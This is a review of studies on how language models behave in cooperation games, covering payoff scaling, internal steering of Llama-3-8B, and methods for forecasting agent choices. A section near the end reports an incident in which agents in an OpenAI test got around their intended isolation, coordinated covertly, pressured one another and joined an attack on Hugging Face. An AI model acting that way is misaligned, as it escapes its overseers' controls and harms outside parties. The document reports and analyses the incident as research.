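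The paper's main conclusion is that the models can play the equilibrium, but their response to familiar words suppresses it. These results only partly support that. The explanation fits Qwen2.5-72B in games with a dominant action, but not the games with mixed equilibria, where the models played poorly even without the familiar words.

### Cooperators paired with a defector

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models in the named dilemma. Two larger models kept cooperating with each other. When one of them faced Llama-3-8B, the smaller model defected and the larger one soon did the same.

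They describe this as contagion, but it could also be ordinary retaliation. Either way, the larger models' cooperation depended on their partner's moves as well as the prompt's wording.

The first version of the paper also reports that swapping which model was called Agent A changed the outcome. With private reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.96 when the larger model was Agent A and 0.80 when the smaller one was. The researchers attribute this gap of 1.16 to the roles, but it could easily have arisen by chance if it rests on only a few runs, because Qwen2.5-32B's self-play scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 under the same prompt.

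### Reading a provisional choice after each layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and a last step converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. With a method called the logit lens, researchers can apply this last step to the list from each earlier layer and read off a provisional choice.

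Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used it on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31. They compared only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect", scaled to add up to 1. "Defect" was more probable for roughly the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose steeply to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer. The final probability of "Cooperate" was 0.821 in Llama-3-70B, which cooperates in the actual game.

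The researchers call the late rise a cooperative override, which implies that the model first favours the equilibrium action and then suppresses it. The early lead for "Defect" is weak evidence of that. The last step is trained to work on the final layer's numbers, so it may give misleading results when applied to earlier layers. The early layers might also favour the word "Defect" whatever the payoffs are. Repeating the reading with swapped payoffs, as in Ong's experiment, would help distinguish these possibilities.

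Another result from the paper's first version is evidence against an early calculation of the equilibrium. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal numbers. The classifiers identified the opponent's last move with up to 96 percent accuracy, but predicted whether the model would choose the equilibrium action with at most 56 percent accuracy, little better than guessing.

The final reading of 0.393 also doesn't match Llama-3-8B's actual play, in which the model cooperates in only about 2 percent of rounds. The internal tests used invented game histories and left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message, so their conditions differed somewhat from those of actual play.

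Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then looked for the origin of the cooperative rise in the base version of Llama-3-8B, which was trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The rise was stronger in the base version, where the probability of "Cooperate" peaked near 0.99 and stayed high through the last layer. In this model, at least, later training reduced a tendency that was already present. The researchers suggest that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they did not test this.

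### Changing the choice from the inside

Measuring a model's internal activations shows only what accompanies a choice. To test what causes the choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos altered Llama-3-8B's activations while it processed the prompt.

They first looked for a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers. They averaged the numbers for prompts that showed a history of mutual cooperation, did the same for prompts in which the opponent had defected, and subtracted one average from the other. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then h · v measures how far the list points that way. The researchers replaced this amount with a value c of their choice:

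h − (h · v)v + cv

They made this change at one layer and only at the last position in the text. As they raised c from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to about 0.93, and the model still wrote fluent English. Adding a multiple of v at every position in three layers also changed the choice, but large multiples turned the model's output into gibberish.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's own control tests weaken their paper's description of the override in Llama-3-8B as a single direction. When they extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts, the new directions were almost identical to one another but nearly at right angles to the original. They also tested three random directions. Without any intervention, the probability of cooperating was just under 0.4.

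| Direction | Probability of cooperating at c = −30 | Probability of cooperating at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Three extracted again | 0.02–0.05 | 0.08–0.51 |
| Three random | 0.04–0.86 | 0.04–0.11 |

The original direction gives the best control, but repeating the same method did not produce it again, and a random push of this size can also more than double the probability of cooperating. The researchers can therefore control the choice from inside the model, but there is much weaker evidence that they have found the mechanism the model normally uses.

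In the first version of the paper, the researchers also claimed that switching off individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between positions in the text, had no effect. They later found that their code had not switched anything off. They repeated the test, this time checking that the heads were off, and still describe the override as spread across the network.

All these interventions used Llama-3-8B, the only one of the four models that defects in the named game, so it is unknown whether a similar change would stop a larger model from cooperating. Newer models may also work differently.

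### Why multiplying the payoffs should not matter

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the units of a game but not its incentives. If U(a) and U(b) are the average payoffs from two actions, then for any positive c,

U(a) ≥ U(b) exactly when cU(a) ≥ cU(b)

so every best response stays a best response, and every Nash equilibrium stays an equilibrium. The same is true for repeated games. If the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 50, 30, 10 and 0, grim trigger sustains cooperation when δ is at least (50 − 30) / (50 − 10) = 0.5, as before. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that the order of the four payoffs also survives adding a constant to all of them.

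The argument fails if part of the situation does not scale with the payoffs. For example, the same paper discusses an incentive scheme in which players reward each other with tokens of fixed value. A token worth 1 is enough to make mutual cooperation worthwhile with the standard payoffs, but it has to be worth 10 if the payoffs are ten times as large.

### What happened when researchers rescaled the payoffs

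Han and colleagues tested this prediction on five models in August and September 2026. An earlier version of the paper, from January, covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had tested the same three models at scales of 0.1, 1 and 10.

In the new experiment, two copies of a model play ten rounds as suspects under interrogation. The actions are "Option A" and "Option B". The penalties are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector whose partner gets 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten values from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The five models played 10,000 games. Their cooperation rates at six of the ten scales, averaged over all languages and personas, were, in percent:

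| Model | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 37 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 64 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 87 | 77 | 75 | 73 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 46 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 82 | 81 | 88 | 65 | 87 |

Each model's cooperation rate varied by more than chance would explain. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was 8 percentage points for Claude and 64 for Grok. Averaging across models hides much of this variation, because GPT and Grok cooperated more at larger scales while Gemini and Qwen generally cooperated less.

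Grok's cooperation rate falls from 88 percent at a scale of 10 to 65 percent at 100, then rises to 87 percent at 1,000. A response to the stakes themselves would probably be steadier. The numbers in the prompt may therefore matter for another reason, perhaps because models rarely see penalties such as 0.06 in training. Number format alone does not explain the effect, at least for Gemini. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by only about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by nearly 10 points.

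Much of the change occurs at payoff scales of 1 or below, which may be why Kundu and colleagues saw no qualitative difference when they multiplied payoffs by 3 or 10.

### Differences between languages

No language made every model more cooperative. At the original scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86 percent of rounds in English, 55 percent in French and 50 percent in Vietnamese. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated least in English, at 74 percent, followed by 78 percent in French and 81 percent in Vietnamese. Across all the combinations tested, language by itself accounts for 1.5 percent of the variation in cooperation, and differences in how models respond to language account for another 17 percent.

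Language also changed the effect of the payoff scale. Grok's cooperation rate in English rose from 14 to 100 percent as the scale increased from 0.01 to 1,000. Claude's rate rose from 35 to 46 percent in English but fell from 65 to 40 percent in French.

The Chinese and Arabic results are harder to interpret because the prompts list the payoffs as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward, so a model could reasonably treat larger numbers as better. Han and colleagues kept this flaw to match the earlier test protocol, and they do not attribute differences in cooperation between languages to language alone. Translation can also change the tone of the story or the meaning of a word such as "cooperative", so the results do not show that models take on the culture of a language.

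### Larger stakes and the evolutionary baseline

Larger stakes also changed the patterns of play. Han and colleagues compared each ten-round record with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The share of records that most resembled constant defection fell from 44 percent at the smallest stakes to 28 percent at the largest. GPT and Grok accounted for most of this drop.

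By contrast, the share of constant defectors rose from 27 to 100 percent as the payoffs grew in a simulated population of 100 players who used the four rules and tended to copy others who earned more.

The simulation depends on scale even though the game's equilibria do not, because its players copy each other with a probability that depends on the absolute difference in payoffs. In the standard version of this rule, a player copies another who earns d more with probability

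1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where β sets how strongly earnings matter. Han and colleagues used a β of 0.1. A difference of 2 then gives a probability of 55 percent. If all payoffs are a hundredth as large, the probability is 50.05 percent, so players copy almost at random and all four rules remain common. If the payoffs are a thousand times as large, players practically always copy the higher earner, and constant defection takes over.

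The contrast is between a population in which successful rules spread and models whose rules do not evolve. Han and colleagues treat this contrast as a description, not evidence that the models have prosocial preferences.

### Familiar words or a preference for cooperation

Models might cooperate because they associate words such as "cooperate" with the right answer, or because they have a more general preference for outcomes that are good for both players. The first explanation predicts that a model will keep choosing the same word when the payoffs change. The second predicts that it will choose the action that helps the other player, whatever that action is called.

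Familiar words affect the choices of some older models. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo kept choosing "cooperate" after the swap had made it the selfish action, and three of the four models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments no longer cooperated constantly without the familiar labels. The base model's result also fits this explanation, because that model had learned only from text and strongly tended towards "Cooperate".

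But wording does not explain all the cooperation, even in older models. Ong found that GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo usually chose the action that helped the other player when the actions were labelled with neutral letters. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen 2.5 7B also cooperated constantly, even though the actions were labelled with colours and the prompt told it to choose only to maximise its own points. That result is weaker evidence, because the prompt listed the cooperative colour first and the model may have just chosen the first option.

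The evidence against a purely verbal explanation is stronger for larger and newer models. Affonso found large differences in cooperation between models even though random letters stood for the actions. These differences therefore cannot come from different reactions to the word "cooperate" in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in the study, cooperated without that word.

Cooperation under neutral labels does not prove a general preference for cooperating either. The games were repeated, so cooperation could serve a model's own interests. A model may also recognise a standard game from its payoffs. In one of Ong's runs, GPT-4o worked out which neutral letter stood for cooperation. The 48 random games are harder to recognise, and testing newer models on them would show whether they still cooperate when the payoffs are unfamiliar.

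Changing the scale of the payoffs can also help distinguish a fixed preference for cooperating from concern for the other player's penalties. Suppose a player values the act of cooperating as much as avoiding 3 units of penalty. In a single round of Han and colleagues' game, defecting saves it 2 or 4 units, depending on the other player's choice. Halving the payoffs reduces that saving to 1 or 2, so the player always cooperates, while doubling them raises it to 4 or 8, so the player never does. A player with such a fixed preference should therefore cooperate less as the payoffs grow. A player who cares about the other's penalties should not respond to scale, because those penalties grow at the same rate as its own.

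GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 cooperated more as the payoffs grew, so neither kind of preference explains their behaviour on its own. Claude's cooperation rate stayed fairly flat, which fits the second kind better, but that rate is an average over personas whose effects changed with the size of the payoffs.

A persona label can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Qwen3 cooperated with its partner in 7 percent of rounds when the prompt described Qwen3 as cooperative and in 80 percent when the prompt described it as selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous, because a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police.

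## How well game results predict what agents will do

Wording, payoffs and language can all change how a model plays, so a result from one game may not hold in another. Someone who wants to forecast an agent's choice can draw on the game's equilibrium, the average behaviour of people, the model's record in other games, and a strategy inferred from the agent's past moves.

### Forecasting the last round

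In the last round of Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57 percent of games, Gemini 3 Pro in none and GPT-4.1 in about 2 percent. The equilibrium forecast is 0 percent for every model. People cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds, so 15 percent is a reasonable forecast based on human play. The simplest forecast from past moves is that a model will repeat its cooperation rate from round 9.

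| Forecast for round 10 (percent) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Human average | 15 | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| Same rate as in round 9 | 56 | 54 | 47 | 33 |
| *What happened* | *57* | *0* | *2* | |

The equilibrium forecast comes out slightly ahead because two of the three models defect. But the order of the top two methods depends on the error measure. Under root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, the human forecast is off by 27 points and the equilibrium forecast by 33. Three models are also too few to rank the methods in general.

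Past moves are much more useful for predicting earlier rounds than the last one. A common score for forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0, so lower is better. After round 1, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 68 percent of rounds, and forecasting a 68 percent chance of cooperation every time scores 0.22. Forecasting 92.8 percent after the partner cooperates and 4.5 percent after the partner defects scores 0.06. This slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the same data supply both the forecast and the test. A strategy inferred from past moves can still predict well while the situation stays the same, but the last round is a new situation, and the previous nine rounds are of little help in predicting it.

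### Equilibrium and human averages over 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared models with both yardsticks over a much wider range of games. It copied a 2014 experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games for two players. In every game, each player got 10 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. A player who cooperated alone got between 0 and 10, and one who defected alone got between 5 and 15, depending on the game, which gives 121 games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperation is dominant or the best response depends on what the other player does.

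Three small open models played each game 20 times. Taking the square root of the published squared errors gives the typical miss for a single game, in percentage points:

| Whose cooperation rate | Forecast from human averages | Forecast from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 19 |
| People | – | 31 |

Human averages predict the behavior of Llama and Mistral better than equilibrium does, but equilibrium is better for Qwen, although the three models are of similar size. Averaging across games would hide this difference because the two predictors have similar overall cooperation rates, 48 percent for people and 50 percent for equilibrium. In a single game, the equilibrium rate typically differs from people's rate by 31 points.

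Llama's resemblance to people also depended on how the researchers collected its answers. Its one-word answers looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only when the researchers guided the model through several reasoning steps and had Qwen discard replies that contained arithmetic errors or contradictions. They had also rewritten the instructions repeatedly to remove misunderstandings, such as the idea that the aim was to beat the other player. An agent in ordinary use would not have this preparation, so its choices could differ considerably.

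The paper's title refers to both replication and prediction, but the evidence so far supports only replication. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used Llama to forecast human play in 320 further combinations of payoffs and registered a plan to test the forecasts with human players, but nobody has yet reported that experiment.

A human average is also a weak forecast for one agent because it combines people who follow different rules, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all follow the same rule. The earlier researchers classified about 30 percent of their participants as cooperating only when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector, 20 percent as cooperating whenever mutual cooperation paid more than defecting alone, and 17 percent as always cooperating. Mistral, for example, came close to the rule that 20 percent of people used.

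### A model's record in other games

Llama's play in the 121 games predicted its play in the 320 new ones well. The new games used the same prompt and changed only the payoffs. In both sets, Llama cooperated most when a lone cooperator earned at least as much as a lone defector, except in new games where both of these payoffs were close to zero.

An agent's record in one game is a weaker guide to its behaviour in a game with a different structure. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, a forecast based on GPT-4o's play in the other three dilemmas would have overestimated its cooperation in the public goods game by about 30 percentage points. GPT-5.2 almost always defected in the dilemmas, but this may not reflect skill at maximising its payoff, because it also regularly missed the better equilibrium, mutual cooperation, in the stag hunt.

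### Naming a strategy from a record of moves

Researchers can also infer a model's rule of play with a classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, released in December 2025, describes several classifiers trained on prisoner's dilemma games between simple programs that followed one of four rules. In some games, 5 percent of the moves were random errors. The researchers coded each round by both players' moves and trained the classifiers to name the rule behind each sequence. On the games with errors, the most accurate classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, which was right about 94 percent of the time. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between language models.

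The four rules choose the next move as follows:

| Last round (player, partner) | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperated, defected | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Defected, cooperated | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defected, defected | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

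Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ only after the player has defected. Suppose the two rules are equally likely at first, and a player departs from its rule 5 percent of the time. After a round of mutual defection, the player cooperates with a probability of 95 percent under win-stay, lose-shift and 5 percent under tit-for-tat. Seeing it cooperate there once therefore raises the probability of win-stay, lose-shift from 50 to 95 percent. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation, by contrast, fit every rule except constant defection.

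The researchers kept only the records for which the classifier was more than 90 percent confident, then labelled each record with any other rule that fitted the moves. A record of unbroken cooperation can therefore count towards three rules. This could be why they report such similar shares for Mistral Large: 30 percent tit-for-tat, 26 percent constant cooperation and 24 percent win-stay, lose-shift.

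The 94 percent accuracy also applies only to programs that followed one of the four rules. Nobody knows the true rule behind a language model's moves, if it has one, so there is no comparable figure for models. None of the four rules depends on the round number. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, all the rules that still fit predict cooperation in round 10, but Gemini 3 Pro defects in that round.

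The paper's findings about particular models and languages warrant caution because they conflict. The results section identifies win-stay, lose-shift as the most common rule for Llama 3.1 405B, but the conclusion describes the model as frequently defecting throughout. The main text links Vietnamese prompts to defection, but the appendix links them to unconditional cooperation.

A more informative experiment would control the partner's moves. If the partner defects once and then returns to cooperation, the four rules soon produce different sequences of moves. Researchers could then check whether the rule the classifier assigns to the model predicts its moves in new games.

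### Having the model write its strategy first

Another approach is to ask the model for its whole strategy before the game, so nobody has to infer it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into code. The code takes the history of the game and returns a move, so the model makes no further decisions. A developer can read the code, test it and reject it before an agent uses it.

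The games are simple enough to test each program completely. In a four-player game, a player sees only how many of the other three cooperated in the previous round, which is a number from 0 to 3. Over seven rounds, the number of possible histories a player could face before a move is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461

Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half came from prompts that asked for a selfish strategy, and half from prompts that asked for one that put the group first. They ran each program on all of these histories 30 times, because some make random choices.

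The models produced different programs from the same request. In the public goods game, the group-minded programs from Claude and GPT cooperated in 68 and 67 percent of cases on average, and those from Gemini in 39 percent. Gemini's programs typically cooperated only if all three other players had just done so, while the programs from Claude and GPT often cooperated if at least one other player had.

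This method gives the most reliable forecast of the four-player game, as long as the agent runs the program unchanged. It gives much less information about what the same model would do if it chose each move itself. Researchers could compare the two behaviors by having one model play the same games both ways.

Even a complete test in a small group may not predict what happens in a large one. In one game, players take either a little or a lot from a shared stock that regrows. Groups of four Gemini programs did well with any mix of selfish and group-minded programs. In groups of 64, even those made up entirely of group-minded programs earned a total payoff only halfway between the worst and best possible.

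Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table gives the eventual total payoff, as a percentage of the way from the worst possible result to the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 |
| Shared stock | 91 | 15 |

Selfish programs dominated every game with groups of 64. In the public goods game, this is partly because a larger group weakens the incentive to contribute. The game doubles each contributed unit and splits it equally among all n players, so the contributor gets back 2/n units. A player who contributes 1 unit therefore loses a net 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Anyone forecasting a population's behavior has to account for this before attributing the difference between group sizes to the models.

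### What comparisons with people have found

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, May 2026) reviews 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games. Teo finds that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people. The review cannot give an average difference because Teo could rarely extract the size of the difference from the published abstracts.

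The consistency is weaker than it sounds, because "more cooperative" and "closer to equilibrium" are opposites in a prisoner's dilemma, so a model would fit the pattern whether it cooperated more or less than people. The review also includes exceptions, such as Llama 3, which cooperated less than people, and GPT-4, which coordinated worse. Two of the 15 studies have no human comparison, and another measures how people play against models. Most of the models are several generations old.

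Teo explains the difference with a simple equation. A person's choice is the strategically correct one plus a deviation, δ, that arises because people can't do all the calculations:

human choice = strategic choice + δ

Teo proposes that language models have no such deviation in well-known games, because their training text contains the solutions. No experiment has yet tested the theory, and some existing evidence counts against it. Defecting is the strategic choice in a one-shot dilemma, so GPT-3.5, which cooperated 65 percent of the time, deviated more than humans do. Foster also found that newer models repeated a human mistake in matching pennies almost exactly. The theory better fits the recent models that nearly always defect in one-shot dilemmas, though those models were also told to maximise their points.

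### What people expect of a model

When an agent's partner is a person, forecasts must also account for how people play against models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 72 students, run in April 2024. Each student played a three-person beauty contest for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

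The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against models. The number who chose the equilibrium guess of 0 rose from 3 (4 percent) against people to 11 (15 percent) against models. Six of those 11 said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. This is surprising because one player's win in this game is usually another's loss.

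Both expectations were wrong about these models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 each chose 50. Their opponents lost nothing by misjudging them, however. If two players choose 50 and the third chooses x, the target, two-thirds of the average, is

(2/3) × (100 + x)/3

For x = 0 this is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 wins, so a person can do well against a model while being quite wrong about it.

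The size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone played against people before models, so some of the change may come from practice. In one of the four sessions, the contest against people was the first task. Without that session, the average difference falls from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The result is still a reason not to use data from games between people to forecast how people will treat an agent, especially since newer models may have changed what people expect.

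### From fixed partners to populations

Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether cooperation between fixed partners carries over to a changing population. They compared four ways of supporting cooperation among six players: five models, with Gemini 3 Flash entered both with and without reasoning. Two of the methods rely on repeated play:

- With repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
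- With reputation, players change partners every round and see what the new partner did before. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

The other two rely on commitment. With mediation, a player can delegate its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating and defecting give the same result. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

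With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 1.5, both end up with 1.5. Cooperation then becomes dominant, because a player who cooperates gets 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The table shows average payoffs over four social dilemmas, from 0 for universal defection to 100 for universal cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

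| Method | Six players equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Equilibrium theory does not predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation with the fuller record, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation. Where play repeats, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under all four, so the theory is compatible with any score from 0 to 100.

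A model's payoff with a fixed partner also poorly predicted its payoff with changing partners. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most of the six with fixed partners, at 65, and the least with changing partners, at 20 and 9. Qwen3 30B earned the second-lowest payoff with fixed partners, at 54, and the highest with changing partners, at 40 and 32. There is no sign that the ranking with fixed partners holds with changing ones, though the margins of error are wide. A low payoff can mean either that a model defected or that others exploited it.

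The models also used reputation strangely. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They did better when another round was less likely, although a good reputation should then be less valuable.

Payoffs can be high on average but unequal between agents. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it could get if every agent cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56 and GPT-4o 45. Someone deploying an agent would want to know both the average payoff and the agent's own.

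Competition between models raised cooperation here, but it led to selfish play in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied. The results probably differ because of what players can respond to. The agents in the large groups were anonymous, saw only how many others had cooperated, and could not make agreements, so a selfish agent benefited from others' contributions and no one could single it out in response.

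Letting agents communicate doesn't reliably solve this problem, because Shi and colleagues found that some models often don't make the moves they announce. Messages may matter more when agents share a goal, as the agents did in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the rest of the group could learn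 from the results.

These cases show that agents can cooperate outside a designed game, even when doing so appears to put them at a disadvantage. They also show that communication can help a group achieve more, because the investigators judge that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's results, even if it had run for a long time. The cooperation benefited the group at the expense of others, as it does when sellers keep prices high.

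The cases are much weaker evidence that the agents were altruistic. Redwood Research, which published the same report, describes recruiter agents that looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One recruiter argued that its target had no score to lose, because the agents believed that the scoring system would disqualify it anyway. How prosocial such a sacrifice is depends on how much the agent gives up. An agent that sees a 1 percent chance of passing its test gives up much less by abandoning it than one that sees a 90 percent chance.

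These cases also can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. The investigators looked only at agents that had used the message board. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. To calculate a rate, they would need to know how many agents had the chance to make a sacrifice and how many declined.

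*AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, November 2026) reported three hypotheses about why agents sacrifice their own chances, from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Models trained to be agreeable may give in to repeated requests. They may repeat patterns of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing. Or their training may have rewarded them for the success of a group. An experimenter could begin to distinguish these hypotheses by giving agents a harmless task with a known chance of success, and varying whether other agents ask for the sacrifice, how often they ask, and who benefits. If agents gave up their chances only under repeated pressure, that would support the first hypothesis.

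One game result fits the incident. GPT 5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's test, was most generous in Perrault and Wilder's simulation when the prompt described the other model as its copy or as having similar goals. Many of the agents exchanging messages in the incident were copies of one another with a common aim. But Perrault and Wilder published their result in October, after the incident, so it did not predict the incident.

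An experiment of this kind probably could not have predicted the incident either. In a game, the experimenter lists every available move, but the agents in July acted through a channel that OpenAI had not intended to give them. Games can indicate how an agent will choose between known options when its interests conflict with those of others, but they are less informative about which options it will find in an open environment.

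Some real tasks are closer to a game. Willis and colleagues describe many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down when too many of them use it heavily. The choice between restraint and heavy use is much like the one in the paper's shared-stock game. To test transfer directly, researchers could measure how model versions behave in that game, use the results to forecast how the same versions would use such a service, and compare the forecast with the service's logs.

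### What a prediction has to specify

"Gemini will defect in the last round" is too vague to test. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round of Affonso's games, but de Melo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round when the prompt described its partner as cooperative. A testable prediction is that Gemini 3 Pro will defect in the last round against tit-for-tat when it is given Affonso's prompt with neutral letters for the choices, shown the full history, and told that there will be ten rounds.

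Each part of that statement can change the answer:

- The model version matters because cooperation can rise or fall sharply from one release to the next.
- The prompt matters because a stated goal, a persona or the label "Cooperate" can change the choice.
- The interface determines what the agent sees and how often it acts, which was enough to move one model's prices from near the monopoly level to near equilibrium.
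- The partner matters because most models respond strongly to its moves, and some respond to its description.
- The horizon includes both the number of rounds and whether the agent knows it.

A forecast should also give a probability that its evidence can support. Affonso's published percentages for Gemini 3 Pro are consistent with about 61 games, none of which ended in cooperation. If the model really cooperated in 5 percent of last rounds, the chance of seeing no cooperation in 61 independent games would be

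0.95⁶¹ ≈ 0.04

The record therefore justifies a forecast of at most about 5 percent under the same conditions, but not exactly zero. The uncertainty is larger for a new partner or a different prompt, and more games under the old conditions would not reduce it.
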